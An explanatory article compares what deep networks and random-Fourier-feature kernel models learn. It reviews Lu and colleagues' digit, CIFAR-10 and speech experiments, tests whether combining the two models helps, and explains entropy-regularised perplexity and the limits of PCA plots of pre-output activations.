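# Do deep networks and kernel models learn the same thing? Comparing their representations and explaining why combining them can help

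## What is compared when two models learn the same labels?

Deep networks and kernel models can both learn to sort images, sounds or other data into classes from labelled examples. A deep network passes each input through several layers of learned weights, so training shapes its features, the intermediate quantities from which it computes an answer. A kernel model is a linear model on features that its designer fixes in advance by choosing a kernel function, a formula for how similar two inputs are. On some tasks the two reach almost the same accuracy, but they may still have learned different things, because two models with equal error rates can fail on different inputs and can represent the same inputs quite differently.

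Researchers compare deep networks and kernel models to learn what each adds beyond what any competent model would learn from the same labels, and to choose models worth combining. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists designing ensembles, which are groups of models that vote or average, among the uses of such comparisons.

A classifier of handwritten digits, for example, takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, and assigns it to one of ten classes. Lu, May and colleagues (2016), in *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods*, trained both a deep network and a kernel model on 6.75 million such images, made up of 50,000 originals from the standard MNIST collection and distorted copies of them. They considered it informative to ask what the two models had learned only if both performed about equally well and yet used different aspects of the data.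 If one model is weaker, the two may differ only because it has missed something.

### From pixels to ten scores

The deep network that worked best on the digits had four hidden layers, of 1,000, 2,000, 2,000 and 2,000 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function g. With x for the 784 pixels, the first two layers compute

h₁ = g(W₁x + b₁),  h₂ = g(W₂h₁ + b₂),

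and the other two continue in the same way. Without g, the four layers would collapse into a single matrix multiplication. A last linear step then turns the 2,000 numbers of the fourth layer into ten:

s = W₅h₄ + b₅.

These ten scores, one per digit, are the pre-output activations, also known as logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For class j,

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₁₀)).

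If an image gets a score of 5 for "4", 3 for "9" and 0 for each of the other eight digits, the softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 84% for "4", 11% for "9" and about 0.6% for each of the rest. Adding the same number to all ten scores doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between scores affect the prediction.

Training lowers the average of −log p for the correct digit in many small steps, each of which adjusts all five weight matrices (about 10.8 million weights) together. A mistake at the output therefore changes the first layer too, so what a hidden unit responds to after training depends on the images' labels.

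### Kernels and the Gram matrix

A kernel function k takes two inputs and returns one number. Two common choices are the Gaussian and the Laplacian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)  and  k(x, y) = exp(−λ‖x − y‖₁),

where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between two images and ‖x − y‖₁ is the sum of their absolute pixel differences. Both kernels equal 1 for identical images and fall towards 0 as the images grow apart. The constants σ and λ set how fast.

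The Gram matrix K is the n by n table of kernel values between all pairs of n inputs, with k(xᵢ, xⱼ) in row i and column j. A similarity formula must be positive definite to serve as a kernel. *Kernel methods in machine learning*, a review of the field, defines this to mean that for any set of inputs and any numbers cᵢ, the sum of cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ over all pairs is never negative. Every kernel that meets this condition is an inner product of feature vectors, k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), for some map φ from inputs to feature vectors. For the Gaussian kernel, φ(x) has infinitely many coordinates, but standard kernel methods never compute it because K contains everything they need.

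That convenience has a price, which is easiest to see in kernel ridge regression, the method that picks the function with the smallest squared error plus a penalty on complexity. By a result known as the representer theorem, the best function is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples,

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ),

with one coefficient per example. *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (2026) gives the coefficients in closed form: a = (K + μnI)⁻¹y, where y holds the labels, μ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. For the digits, one would solve this ten times with the same K, each time with a y that is 1 for images of one digit and 0 for all others.

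K has n² entries. For 6.75 million images, that is about 4.6 × 10¹³ numbers, or 180 terabytes at four bytes each, and a direct solution takes a number of operations that grows with n³. Iterative solvers avoid the inversion and can recompute entries instead of storing them, but each step on the full problem still takes n² operations (Vitale, Meanti and colleagues, 2026, *BLOKS*). A good preconditioner transforms the system so that the solver needs fewer steps, but *Make the most of what you have* (2025) reports that even then, in the most optimistic setting, the work is quadratic in the size of the data. Prediction is also slow because each new image must be compared with every training image.

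Large kernel models therefore still rely on approximations in 2026. One family, the Nyström method, gives coefficients to only m of the n training examples, picked at random. Vitale and colleagues scale it to 3.2 million coefficients. Lu and colleagues used a different method for their digit classifier.

### Random Fourier features

Rahimi and Recht introduced the idea in 2007 in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. They proposed replacing the infinite vector φ(x) with an explicit list z(x) of D numbers whose inner products approximate the kernel, z(x)·z(y) ≈ k(x, y). One can then train an ordinary linear model on z(x) without the Gram matrix.

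The construction applies to shift-invariant kernels, those that depend only on the difference x − y. The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels both qualify. By Bochner's theorem, a classical result in harmonic analysis, a continuous kernel of this kind is positive definite exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. Put in words, one can build the kernel by adding up waves of different frequencies, each in a non-negative amount. If the kernel has the value 1 at zero distance, the amounts add up to one, and so they form a probability distribution p(ω) over frequencies. (For the digits a frequency ω is a vector with 784 entries, one per pixel.) The kernel is then an average over random waves:

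k(x, y) = E[cos(ω·(x − y))], with ω drawn from p.

An average is something one can estimate by sampling. What stands in the way is that the cosine mixes x and y, whereas an inner product needs one factor that depends on x alone and another that depends on y alone. A random phase b, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π, solves this. By the usual rule for products of cosines,

2 cos(ω·x + b) cos(ω·y + b) = cos(ω·(x − y)) + cos(ω·(x + y) + 2b),

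and over all values of b the second term on the right averages to zero. What is left is the kernel. So the recipe is to draw D frequencies and D phases once, and to compute for each input the features

zᵢ(x) = √(2/D) cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ),  i = 1, …, D.

The choice of kernel affects only the distribution from which the frequencies ω are drawn. *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition* (May, Garakani and colleagues, 2017) gives the two distributions relevant here. For the Gaussian kernel, each entry of ω comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/σ². For the Laplacian kernel, each entry comes from a Cauchy distribution with scale λ, whose density is 1 / (πλ(1 + (ω/λ)²)). Lu and colleagues give the Gaussian's variance as 1/σ, which is a misprint. In one dimension, if ω is normal with mean 0 and variance v, the average of cos(ωδ) is exp(−vδ²/2), which equals the Gaussian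 kernel exp(−δ²/2σ²) only when v = 1/σ².

The two distributions produce different features. A Gaussian kernel with a large σ gives low frequencies, so its cosines change slowly between similar images. The Laplacian kernel draws ω from a Cauchy distribution, whose fat tails typically make a few entries of ω much larger than the rest. May and colleagues point out that many of the Laplacian kernel's features therefore effectively depend on only a few inputs, which for digits would be a handful of pixels.

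Rahimi and Recht bound the approximation's error for a single pair of inputs with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of bounded random numbers strays far from its expected value. For the cosine formula above with D features, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most 2 exp(−Dε²/8), so using more features lowers the bound. The digit classifier of Lu and colleagues used D = 150,000. With that many features, the approximate kernel value for a given pair of images has at most about a 0.1% chance of being off by more than 0.02.

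Matching the kernel closely is different from classifying well. In a 2008 follow-up, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, the same two researchers proved that with n training examples and D features, the extra error on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n + 1/√D. On a pessimistic reading, a model might need about as many features as training examples, which would undo much of the saving. According to May and colleagues, far fewer are usually enough in practice, and the digit classifier had one feature for every 45 training images.

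### A shallow network with a frozen first layer

Lu and colleagues built a classifier by giving each digit a weight vector wⱼ, computing the ten scores sⱼ = wⱼ·z(x), and putting them through the same softmax that a deep network uses. May and colleagues describe the kernel model as a shallow neural network with one hidden layer of cosine units. The weights from the input to the hidden units are random and fixed. Training fits only the weights from the hidden units to the output, which is a convex optimisation problem, so every local minimum is also a global one.

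For the digits, the kernel model's hidden layer has 150,000 cosine units. It uses roughly 118 million random numbers (150,000 frequencies of 784 entries each, plus the phases), which stay fixed while training sets the 1.5 million weights on the layer's outputs. The deep network has far fewer parameters in total, all of them learned.

Both models take in the same pixels, produce ten scores and apply the softmax. They differ in depth and in whether the labels can influence the hidden layers. Shuffling the digit labels and retraining both models from the same random draws would change the deep network's hidden layers but leave the kernel model's 150,000 cosine features for any image exactly the same. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, use the same criterion in their theory of very wide networks, where feature learning is absent if the internal representations do not depend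 on the training target.

When a model's features are fixed, training can separate the classes only by adjusting the output weights. For example, a 4 and a 9 that share most of their ink are close together under a Gaussian kernel on pixels, and they stay close no matter how many labelled examples distinguish the two digits. Training a deep network also changes its hidden layers, which can move the representations of the two digits far apart.

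Fixed features favor some functions over others. The error guarantee in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* covers functions whose weight on each possible feature stays below a constant times the probability of drawing that feature. A function that relies heavily on frequencies the distribution rarely produces is either not covered or needs a much larger constant, which weakens the guarantee. Choosing a kernel and its bandwidth therefore means assuming, before training, what kind of function will separate the classes.

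The same paper gives a rough idea of the tradeoff in leaving features unlearned. Rahimi and Recht compared random features with Adaboost, which picks its features one after another to fit the data. On three classification problems, the random version needed more features to reach a similar accuracy but took only a tenth to a thousandth of the total computing time. The features in that test were simple thresholds on a single input variable, so the exact figures are weak evidence about images. The pattern recurs in the digit example, which used 150,000 cosines compared with layers of at most 2,000 units.

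Some kernel models use the labels to select their features. May and colleagues draw a pool of random features, train on it briefly, keep the features with the largest output weights, replace the others with fresh draws, and repeat. Each feature kept is still a random cosine, but the selection depends on the labels. Models that adapt the kernel to the data in this or other ways are feature-learning kernel models. "Kernel model" alone refers to those with fixed features.

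### Representations and where to read them

Comparing what two models have learned requires an object that both have, usually a representation. A representation is a matrix R of the model's activations at one stage of its computation on a set of n inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. Klabunde and colleagues define it this way for any layer of a network, and the definition also applies to the kernel model when it is viewed as a shallow network. A similarity measure takes two such matrices and returns a number. Both models must see the same inputs in the same order so that the rows correspond, but the columns need not correspond or even be equal in number.

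For the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set, the digit classifiers offer these places to read:

| Stage | Deep network | Kernel model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | one matrix of 10,000 × 1,000 and three of 10,000 × 2,000 | one matrix of 10,000 × 150,000 (the cosine features) |
| Gram matrix | 10,000 × 10,000 for each layer | 10,000 × 10,000, from the features or directly from the kernel function |
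| Pre-output activations | 10,000 × 10 | 10,000 × 10 |

The last hidden layer is a common default; *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, uses representations from that layer unless otherwise noted. We can't write down an exact kernel model's feature matrix when φ(x) is infinitely long, but its Gram matrix is still finite. A deep network's layer also has a Gram matrix, RRᵀ, which contains the inner products between all pairs of rows of R. The two models' Gram matrices have the same shape, whatever the models' widths. For 10,000 images, a Gram matrix is also small enough to store, unlike the one for the full training set.

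The choice of stage matters more for the kernel model than for the deep network, because the kernel model's features and Gram matrix follow a fixed formula that training does not change. Comparing them with the deep network's learned layers therefore reveals nothing about what the kernel model learned from the labels. Everything it learned is in the output weights, whose effect appears only in the pre-output activations.

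Another advantage of the pre-output activations is that both matrices have ten columns, one for each class. The columns also line up, so the one for "7" in the deep network and the one for "7" in the kernel model refer to the same digit. Klabunde and colleagues therefore treat outputs as directly comparable, column by column. They warn against using measures there that ignore column order. Under such a measure, two models would count as equivalent even if they assigned full certainty to different classes. Even with the columns matched, one model's scores may be larger throughout than the other's, or shifted by an amount that the softmax cancels.

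Hidden units have no natural one-to-one match between models. Swapping two units in a layer of the deep network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. The numbering of units is therefore arbitrary, and unit 17 of one trained network has no particular relation to unit 17 of another, even if both have the same architecture and training data. In the kernel model, a fresh draw of frequencies gives 150,000 different cosines but very nearly the same kernel. A one-to-one pairing between the two models is impossible anyway, because the deep network has 2,000 units and the kernel model has 150,000.

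Comparing two models' internal representations can also give a different result from comparing their outputs. Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the disagreement. But two digit classifiers could give the same answer for every test image and still arrange those images quite differently in their internal representations.

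## What did the first large comparison of networks and kernel models find?

The digit classifiers belong to a larger experiment, which Lu and colleagues first posted in 2014 and revised in 2016. They presented it as the first direct comparison of deep networks and kernel models on large problems. On four tasks, a kernel model with enough random Fourier features came close to a deep network or slightly beat it. Adding the two models' scores gave a lower error than either model alone on all four tasks. They inferred from the lower error that the two families learn "different yet complementary representations" of the data.

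Later work on speech has strengthened the first result. The inference is less well supported, mainly because Lu and colleagues never tested whether combining two networks would help as much as combining a network with a kernel model.

### The tasks and the models

Two of the tasks use images. One is the digits, and the other is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories. Lu and colleagues trained on 40,000 of these photographs, kept 10,000 as a validation set for choosing among models, and tested on the standard test set of 10,000.

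The other two tasks are speech recognition in Bengali and Cantonese, with 20 hours of recorded telephone conversation for training and 20 for testing in each language. The recogniser cuts the audio into short overlapping frames, one every 10 milliseconds, and describes each frame by 360 numbers. The acoustic model, the part Lu and colleagues varied, estimates the probability that each frame belongs to each of 1,000 phonetic states (fragments of speech sounds in context). A decoder then combines these probabilities with a language model to produce text. The token error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words for Bengali, or characters for Cantonese. The error rates are near 70% because the recordings are noisy, the speech is spontaneous and there is little text for building a language model.

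The kernel models used 4 million random features for CIFAR-10 and 150,000 to 200,000 for speech. All the networks were fully connected, so every unit received input from every unit in the layer before. The best network for CIFAR-10 had three hidden layers, and the best for speech had four layers of 2,000 units. The speech comparison also included IBM's own network, which had five layers of 1,024 units.

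Lu and colleagues tuned the networks more than the kernel models. For a kernel model, they adjusted the bandwidth, the number of features and the training step size. For a network, they also searched over depth, width, momentum, regularisation and the settings for pretraining without labels, and they remark that choosing the best network from hundreds or thousands of candidates is fairly common. A single model took about equally long to train in both families. On Bengali, a kernel model with 25,000 features needed just under 20 passes through the data at 15 minutes each, and a four-layer network needed about 10 passes at 28 minutes each, plus 12 hours of pretraining.

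### Error rates, alone and combined

To combine a network and a kernel model, Lu and colleagues took a weighted sum of their pre-output activations. For class j, the combined score is

sⱼ = u·sⱼ(network) + v·sⱼ(kernel),

and the class with the highest combined score wins. Suppose the network scores an image of a 4 at 3 for "4" and 4 for "9", which is a mistake, while the kernel model scores it at 5 for "4" and 3 for "9". With equal weights of 0.5, the combined scores are 4 and 3.5, and the answer is right. With 0.8 on the network and 0.2 on the kernel model, they are 3.4 and 3.8, and the mistake remains. The weights therefore matter, but Lu and colleagues do not explain how they set them.

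| Test error (%) | Best network | Best kernel model | Combined | Gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 40.3 | 1.9 |
| Bengali (words) | 69.5 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 0.4 |
| Cantonese (characters) | 66.3 | 65.7 | 64.9 | 0.8 |

Each family has the lower error on two of the four tasks, by small margins. On the digits, the network misclassifies 16 fewer images out of 10,000 than the kernel model, but this gap depends on how the network is chosen. Lu and colleagues trained every image model both with and without random noise added to the inputs. Noise cut the kernel model's test error from 1.09% to 0.85%. For the network, noise improved the validation error but raised the test error from 0.69% to 0.77%. Choosing the network by validation error would therefore have selected the one with 0.77%, which reduces the gap to eight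 images.

An appendix reports a Bengali result that is less favorable to combining models. A network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units had a word error of 72.2%, and the best kernel model had 70.0%. Together they reached 69.7%, which was better than either model alone even though the network was much weaker, but still worse than the best four-layer network alone.

Both families do badly on CIFAR-10, and their combination classified 59.7% of the test photographs correctly. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small shared filters, have some knowledge of images built into their design. Lu and colleagues left them out to compare models without that kind of prior knowledge, but acknowledged that they do much better on these photographs. *CoSwin* (2025) reports 90.3% for a standard convolutional network and 96.6% for a hybrid of convolution and transformer, both trained from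 scratch. Pretraining on other images raises accuracy further, to 98.4% for a small transformer in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) and to 99.5% for the original vision transformer, according to the review *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025).

Fully connected networks are also no longer the best models for speech recognition. May and colleagues note that the best systems around 2017 used groups of convolutional and recurrent networks. They cite reductions in word error of 1.3 points from replacing a fully connected network with a recurrent one and 1.6 points from replacing it with a convolutional one. Lu and colleagues thus compared kernel models with one fairly plain kind of deep network, and a convolutional network might differ from a kernel model in other ways.

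### Are the gains larger than chance?

On the digits, the combination made 61 errors and the best single model made 69. Testing whether this difference of eight could be luck requires comparing their answers image by image. Let b be the number of images that only the combination got right, and c the number that only the best single model got right, so b − c = 8. If the two were equally good, each of these b + c images would be equally likely to count toward b or c.

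Eight corrections and no new mistakes would be convincing evidence of a real gain, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. But with sixteen corrections and eight new mistakes, that figure rises to about 15%. The gain passes the usual 5% threshold only if corrections and new mistakes total at most 12. Lu and colleagues report neither count, so the MNIST gain could be real or due to chance.

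On CIFAR-10 the combination classifies about 190 more images correctly, so the missing counts matter less. The best single model made about 4,220 errors and the combination about 4,030, so b cannot exceed 4,220 and c cannot exceed 4,030. Even if the two shared no errors at all, which is unrealistic, a lead of 190 would be about 2.1 standard deviations, just past the threshold. With any realistic overlap it passes easily. The unexplained weights are also less of a concern here. If Lu and colleagues tuned them on the test images, that could plausibly explain a handful of corrections, but hardly 190.

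The speech gains are harder to judge. Errors tend to cluster within a conversation, so one can't treat the words as independent. Word error on Bengali also varies a lot between models with almost the same frame accuracy. Going from three to four hidden layers of 2,000 units cut the network's word error from 72.2% to 69.5%, while the share of frames it classified correctly rose only from 71.2% to 71.6%. Doubling the kernel model's features from 25,000 to 50,000 cut word error from 73.1% to 70.2%. When such small changes in a model can shift word error by almost three points, a gain of 0.4 points from combining is weak evidence of any benefit specific to pairing a network with a kernel model.

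### The missing control

If all four gains are real, the network and the kernel model make partly different mistakes, since a combination can't correct an error that both make with confidence. But this difference may not come from the type of model. Two networks trained from different random starting weights also make partly different mistakes, and averaging their scores often lowers the error too.

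The inference therefore needs a control in which the network is combined with a second network of about the same accuracy, using the same rule for choosing weights. If the network gains more from a kernel partner than from another network, the difference between the two model families is a plausible reason for the extra gain. If the gains are equal, any second model would have helped as much. Lu and colleagues do not report results for two networks combined on any of the four tasks.

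They do report some combinations of kernel models with each other, though not as a control. Their largest kernel models are themselves averages. To save time, they split the random features into blocks, trained a separate model on each block and averaged the resulting scores. On CIFAR-10, with noise added in training, the errors were as follows:

| Random features | Blocks of 200,000 averaged | Test error (%) |
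|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 | 43.13 |
| 1 million | 5 | 42.38 |
| 2 million | 10 | 42.26 |
| 4 million | 20 | 42.23 |

Averaging models from the same family helped at first and then stopped. The last ten blocks removed three errors in 10,000 images, whereas adding the network removed about 190. This is the paper's best evidence that the two models really differ, because adding the network reduced errors in a way that further random draws from the same kernel did not.

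It still can't replace a pair of networks. All the blocks approximate the same kernel, and each has a convex training problem, so they learn nearly the same function. Two networks with different starting weights can differ more.

The Bengali results, by contrast, show that a large gain doesn't require combining models from different families. May and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, later explained that the large speech models were averages of blocks with 25,000 features each. The drop from 73.1% to 70.2% therefore appears to come from averaging two kernel models of the same type. Adding the best network to the final kernel model lowered the figure by only another 0.9 points. The first model added usually helps more than a later one, so the two drops aren't directly comparable.

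Lu and colleagues also combined two different kernels, one Gaussian and one Laplacian, by training a model on each and weighting their scores. This raised frame accuracy slightly, but the word error on Bengali was 73% and the character error on Cantonese was 68.8%, both about three points worse than for the best single kernel. These results could mean that a kernel model gains more from a network than from another kernel model, or only that the component models were small. Lu and colleagues do not give the number of features in the two-kernel models, but a single kernel with 25,000 features had a similar word error on Bengali, 73.1%.

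Besides the error rates, Lu and colleagues presented two-dimensional plots of the models' pre-output activations as a sign that the representations differ. They called these findings initial and left a more precise account to future work.

### Equal frame scores, unequal word errors

*A Comparison Between Deep Neural Nets and Kernel Acoustic Models* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up study on speech, found a difference between the two families that accuracy alone does not reveal. It added a third dataset, a 50-hour portion of Broadcast News with 5,000 phonetic states, and scored the models on single frames and on the final text. One of the frame scores is perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct state. A model that always gave the correct state a probability of 1/7 would have a perplexity of 7.

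| Broadcast News | Perplexity | Frames correct (%) | Word error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's network | 7.4 | 50.8 | 16.7 |
| Network with unsupervised pretraining | 6.7 | 52.7 | 16.6 |
| Kernel model | 7.3 | 51.2 | 18.6 |

The kernel model was slightly better than IBM's network at classifying frames, but its word error rate was 1.9 points higher. Its probabilities worked less well in the decoder, in a way that neither perplexity nor frame accuracy measured.

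For Bengali and Cantonese, the sequel's frame scores and token error rates are also close between the families, but the kernel results need care because the best values for each measure come from different models, as the appendix of the first paper shows. The best frame scores came from a model that stacks one kernel on another and uses the labels to reduce the dimension in between, so it is a kernel model that learns features. Its token error rates were 71.2% and 68.1%. The better rates of 70.0% and 65.7% came from single kernels with lower frame accuracy.

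To explain the gap on Broadcast News, Lu and colleagues looked at the entropy of the predictions. For one frame, this is the sum of −p log p over all states, and it is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few of them. Perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct state, not on how the rest is spread. For example, two models may both give the correct state a probability of 0.5. If one puts the other half on a single wrong state, its entropy is 0.69. If the other spreads it evenly over 100 wrong states, its entropy is about 3.0. Their perplexities are the same, but the decoder gets very different sets of alternatives.

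At similar perplexity, the networks had lower entropy than the kernel models. Within each family, word error depended on both perplexity and entropy. Training usually stops when perplexity on held-out data stops falling. When Lu and colleagues trained past that point, perplexity rose a little, entropy fell, and word error continued to improve. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would also lower entropy, but it can't explain the improvement, because they already tuned the scale of the acoustic scores when decoding.

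They therefore proposed to choose the model with the lowest value of

log(perplexity) + entropy

on held-out data, a criterion they call entropy-regularised perplexity. It had an almost linear relationship with word error. Selecting by this rule instead of by perplexity improved the best network from 16.6% to 16.1% and the kernel model from 18.6% to 17.5%.

The gap shrank from 2.0 points to 1.4, so a poor stopping rule had caused only part of it. A better rule of this kind could not have improved the kernel model further, because even its best candidate had a word error of 17.5%. The network could still have improved to 15.8%.

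### How the kernel models caught up

In 2017, May and colleagues nearly closed the rest of the gap between kernel models and deep networks, and they closed it in the 2019 journal version of their paper. They made three changes to the kernel models and then used more features.

One change was a linear bottleneck, which replaces the output layer's weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. With 100,000 features and 5,000 states, the full matrix has 500 million weights, too many for the researchers' graphics cards. The first thin matrix reduces the features to 1,000 numbers and the second turns those into 5,000 scores, for a total of 105 million weights. The bottleneck also works as a form of regularisation, but training is no longer a convex problem.

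They also selected features by their output weights, choosing 100,000 from about 2.5 million candidates over 50 rounds. The selection was consistent, with more than 90% of the Laplacian features kept in round 10 remaining in the final set. Random selection would have kept almost none of them.

The remaining change was to apply the entropy criterion during training. After each pass through the data, the procedure computes the sum of log perplexity and entropy on held-out data, and halves the step size if the sum hasn't improved enough. Across models of both families, the correlation of this sum with token error was between 0.90 and 0.95 on the four datasets. For log perplexity alone it was between −0.23 and 0.31, so log perplexity was nearly useless for ranking well-trained models. May and colleagues suspect that noisy labels explain the difference, because an older speech model had assigned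 the states to the frames automatically, and the new criterion penalises confident disagreement with a wrong label less heavily.

The effect of each change is clearest for the Laplacian kernel. The table gives token error rates on development data, with 100,000 features (200,000 for TIMIT, a small collection of read English sentences). Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Token error (%) | Bengali | Broadcast News | Cantonese | TIMIT |
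|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain kernel model | 74.5 | too large to train | 69.9 | 20.6 |
| With bottleneck | 72.1 | 17.9 | 68.2 | 19.2 |
| With feature selection | 71.1 | 17.1 | 67.5 | 18.6 |
| With entropy criterion | 70.4 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 18.4 |
| Best network | 70.2 | 16.4 | 67.1 | 18.6 |

The networks could also use the bottleneck and the entropy criterion, but gained less from them. In the 2017 version, the final test errors on Broadcast News were 11.7% for the network and 11.9% for the kernel model. The journal version increased the number of features to 400,000, which lowered the kernel model's error to 16.4% on the development data and 11.6% on the test data. The earlier 16.6% and 18.6% are also development errors, so they should be compared with the 16.4%; the test set uses different recordings, which are evidently easier. On the other three test sets, the kernel models' error was 0.5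 points lower than the networks' on Cantonese, 0.1 lower on TIMIT and 0.1 higher on Bengali.

Whether this is parity between a network and a kernel model depends on what counts as a kernel model, because the best systems use feature selection, which makes them feature-learning kernel models. May and colleagues found that selection helped the Laplacian kernel a lot and the Gaussian kernel little. Their explanation is that each Laplacian feature depends mainly on a few inputs, so keeping the useful features amounts to learning which inputs matter. Each Gaussian feature mixes all 360 inputs, so selection can do little to separate the useful inputs from the rest.

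A kernel model with fixed features also came close to the networks. May and colleagues designed a sparse Gaussian kernel, in which each random cosine uses only five of the inputs. Without feature selection, but with the bottleneck and the entropy criterion, it reached 70.9% on Bengali, 16.6% on Broadcast News, 67.1% on Cantonese and 18.4% on TIMIT. It was slightly ahead of the best network on TIMIT and at most 0.7 points behind on the other three. May and colleagues did not use the labels to choose individual features, but they got the idea for the kernel from seeing how much selection had helped the Laplacian one.

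Even after the kernel models caught up in word error, the lowest entropy among the networks was still below the lowest among the kernel models on all four datasets. On Broadcast News, for example, the two values were 1.27 and 1.43. Models with nearly the same word error can therefore still distribute their probabilities differently. Combining such a pair would have been a cleaner test of complementarity, but neither sequel reports combining a network with a kernel model.

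### The number of weights at equal performance

The kernel models needed many more learned weights than the networks to reach similar scores. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with two small models for Bengali. A network with one hidden layer of 500 units has 360 × 500 + 500 × 1,000 = 680,000 weights and a perplexity of 3.9. A kernel model with 10,000 random features has 10 million output weights, about 15 times as many, and a slightly worse perplexity of 4.0 on held-out data and 4.1 on test data. To match the network's 3.9 on the test data, the kernel model needed 25,000 features and 25 million weights, 37 times as many as the network.

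Both models in this example have one hidden layer, so depth can't explain the difference in size. Lu and colleagues attribute it to using random features instead of features adapted to the data, and describe it as a trade-off for convenience.

Adding features did not bring the kernel models down to the perplexity of the larger networks. On the Bengali test data, a network with four layers of 2,000 units and about 15 million weights reached a perplexity of 3.4. A Laplacian kernel model fell from 4.4 with 2,000 features to 3.8 with 100,000, and stayed at 3.8 with 200,000 features and 200 million weights.

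Even after the later improvements, kernel models needed many more weights than networks to reach the same accuracy. On Broadcast News, a network with four layers of 2,000 units and a bottleneck had a word error rate of 16.4% on the development data with about 20 million weights. The smallest kernel model to match it also had a bottleneck, but used 200,000 selected features and about 205 million weights.

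## What does a PCA plot of pre-output activations show?

Alongside their error rates, Lu and colleagues presented plots from two methods that map high-dimensional points onto a plane. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the points vary most and projects them onto the first two. t-SNE arranges the points so that close neighbours stay close. A PCA plot of pre-output activations can reveal a large difference between two models. But with ten equally separated classes, it shows less than a quarter of the variance between the classes, and chance largely determines which part it shows.

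### From scores to a plot

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the same n inputs through the model and store the scores in a matrix with n rows and C columns, one column per class.
2. Subtract from each row its own mean.
3. Subtract from each column its own mean. Call the result X.
4. Compute the C by C covariance matrix XᵀX/n and its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.
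5. Multiply X by the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which gives two coordinates per input.

The second step removes the shift common to all ten scores, which doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. If each of the ten scores is 100 higher for one image than for another, the two images have identical probabilities, but their score vectors are 316 units apart. Without this step, the first principal component could mostly reflect such shifts.

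Skipping the subtraction of row means could even create a false difference between networks and kernel models. For each training example, the gradient of −log p with respect to the ten scores sums to zero, so plain gradient steps never change the sum of the ten output weight vectors. A kernel model whose output weights start at zero therefore has no shift common to all ten scores. A network that starts from random output weights keeps such a shift unless regularisation shrinks it. Lu and colleagues do not mention subtracting row means.

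### The plots from 2014

For speech, Lu and colleagues averaged each model's pre-output activations over the frames of each phonetic state, which gave 1,000 points per model, and ran PCA on each model's points separately. They coloured each point by phone, the speech sound the state belongs to, because there are only about 40 to 60 phones. In the kernel model's plot, states of the same phone tended to clump together, most visibly the blue points, which were scattered in the network's plot.

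Lu and colleagues plotted 1,000 test images of digits. In the PCA plots, the network's points looked more spread out than the kernel model's, especially for 3s and 6s. The t-SNE plots showed ten well-separated clusters for each model, as expected with error rates below 1%, but the clusters' relative positions differed. It was unclear to Lu and colleagues whether a linear transformation could turn one plot into the other, which they took as a hint that each model embeds the data in its own nonlinear way.

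They called the speech results preliminary and suspected that the Gaussian kernel causes the clumps. This is plausible, since a Gaussian kernel tends to give similar inputs similar scores, and states of the same phone often sound alike. They had also trained Laplacian models on the same recordings, but they do not show a plot of one, which would have tested the idea.

The clumps could also reflect how confident the model is. A model that divides its probability among several states of the same phone gives those states similar average scores. In a follow-up paper, Lu and colleagues found that kernel models spread their probabilities more widely than networks with similar perplexity, so the plots may show the same difference.

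### What a plane leaves out

Suppose a classifier separates its C classes equally well, so that the average score vectors of any two classes are the same distance apart. After the row means are gone, the average for class c is a(e_c − 1/C), where e_c has a 1 in position c and 0 elsewhere, and a sets the scale. The covariance matrix of these C averages is

(a²/C)(I − J/C),

where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. Multiplying this matrix by any vector whose entries sum to zero gives the same vector times a²/C. There are C − 1 independent directions of this kind, so the matrix has C − 1 equal eigenvalues. For ten digits that makes nine, and a plane shows 2/9 of the between-class variance, or 22%. For 1,000 equally separated phonetic states it shows 2/999, or 0.2%.

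Trained networks can come close to this arrangement. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept training long after the training error reached zero. The class means in the last hidden layer moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, and the output weights lined up with them. The class means of the pre-output activations are then equally spaced too. Lu and colleagues stopped training early and do not report eigenvalues, so it is unclear how close their models came to this arrangement.

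When all nine eigenvalues are equal, every plane captures the same variance, so the plane PCA returns is arbitrary. Some planes put the average "4" and the average "9" at the same point, and others put them far apart, although the true distance between them is the same as between any other two digit averages. No flat plot can preserve all these distances, because at most three points in a plane can be equally far from each other.

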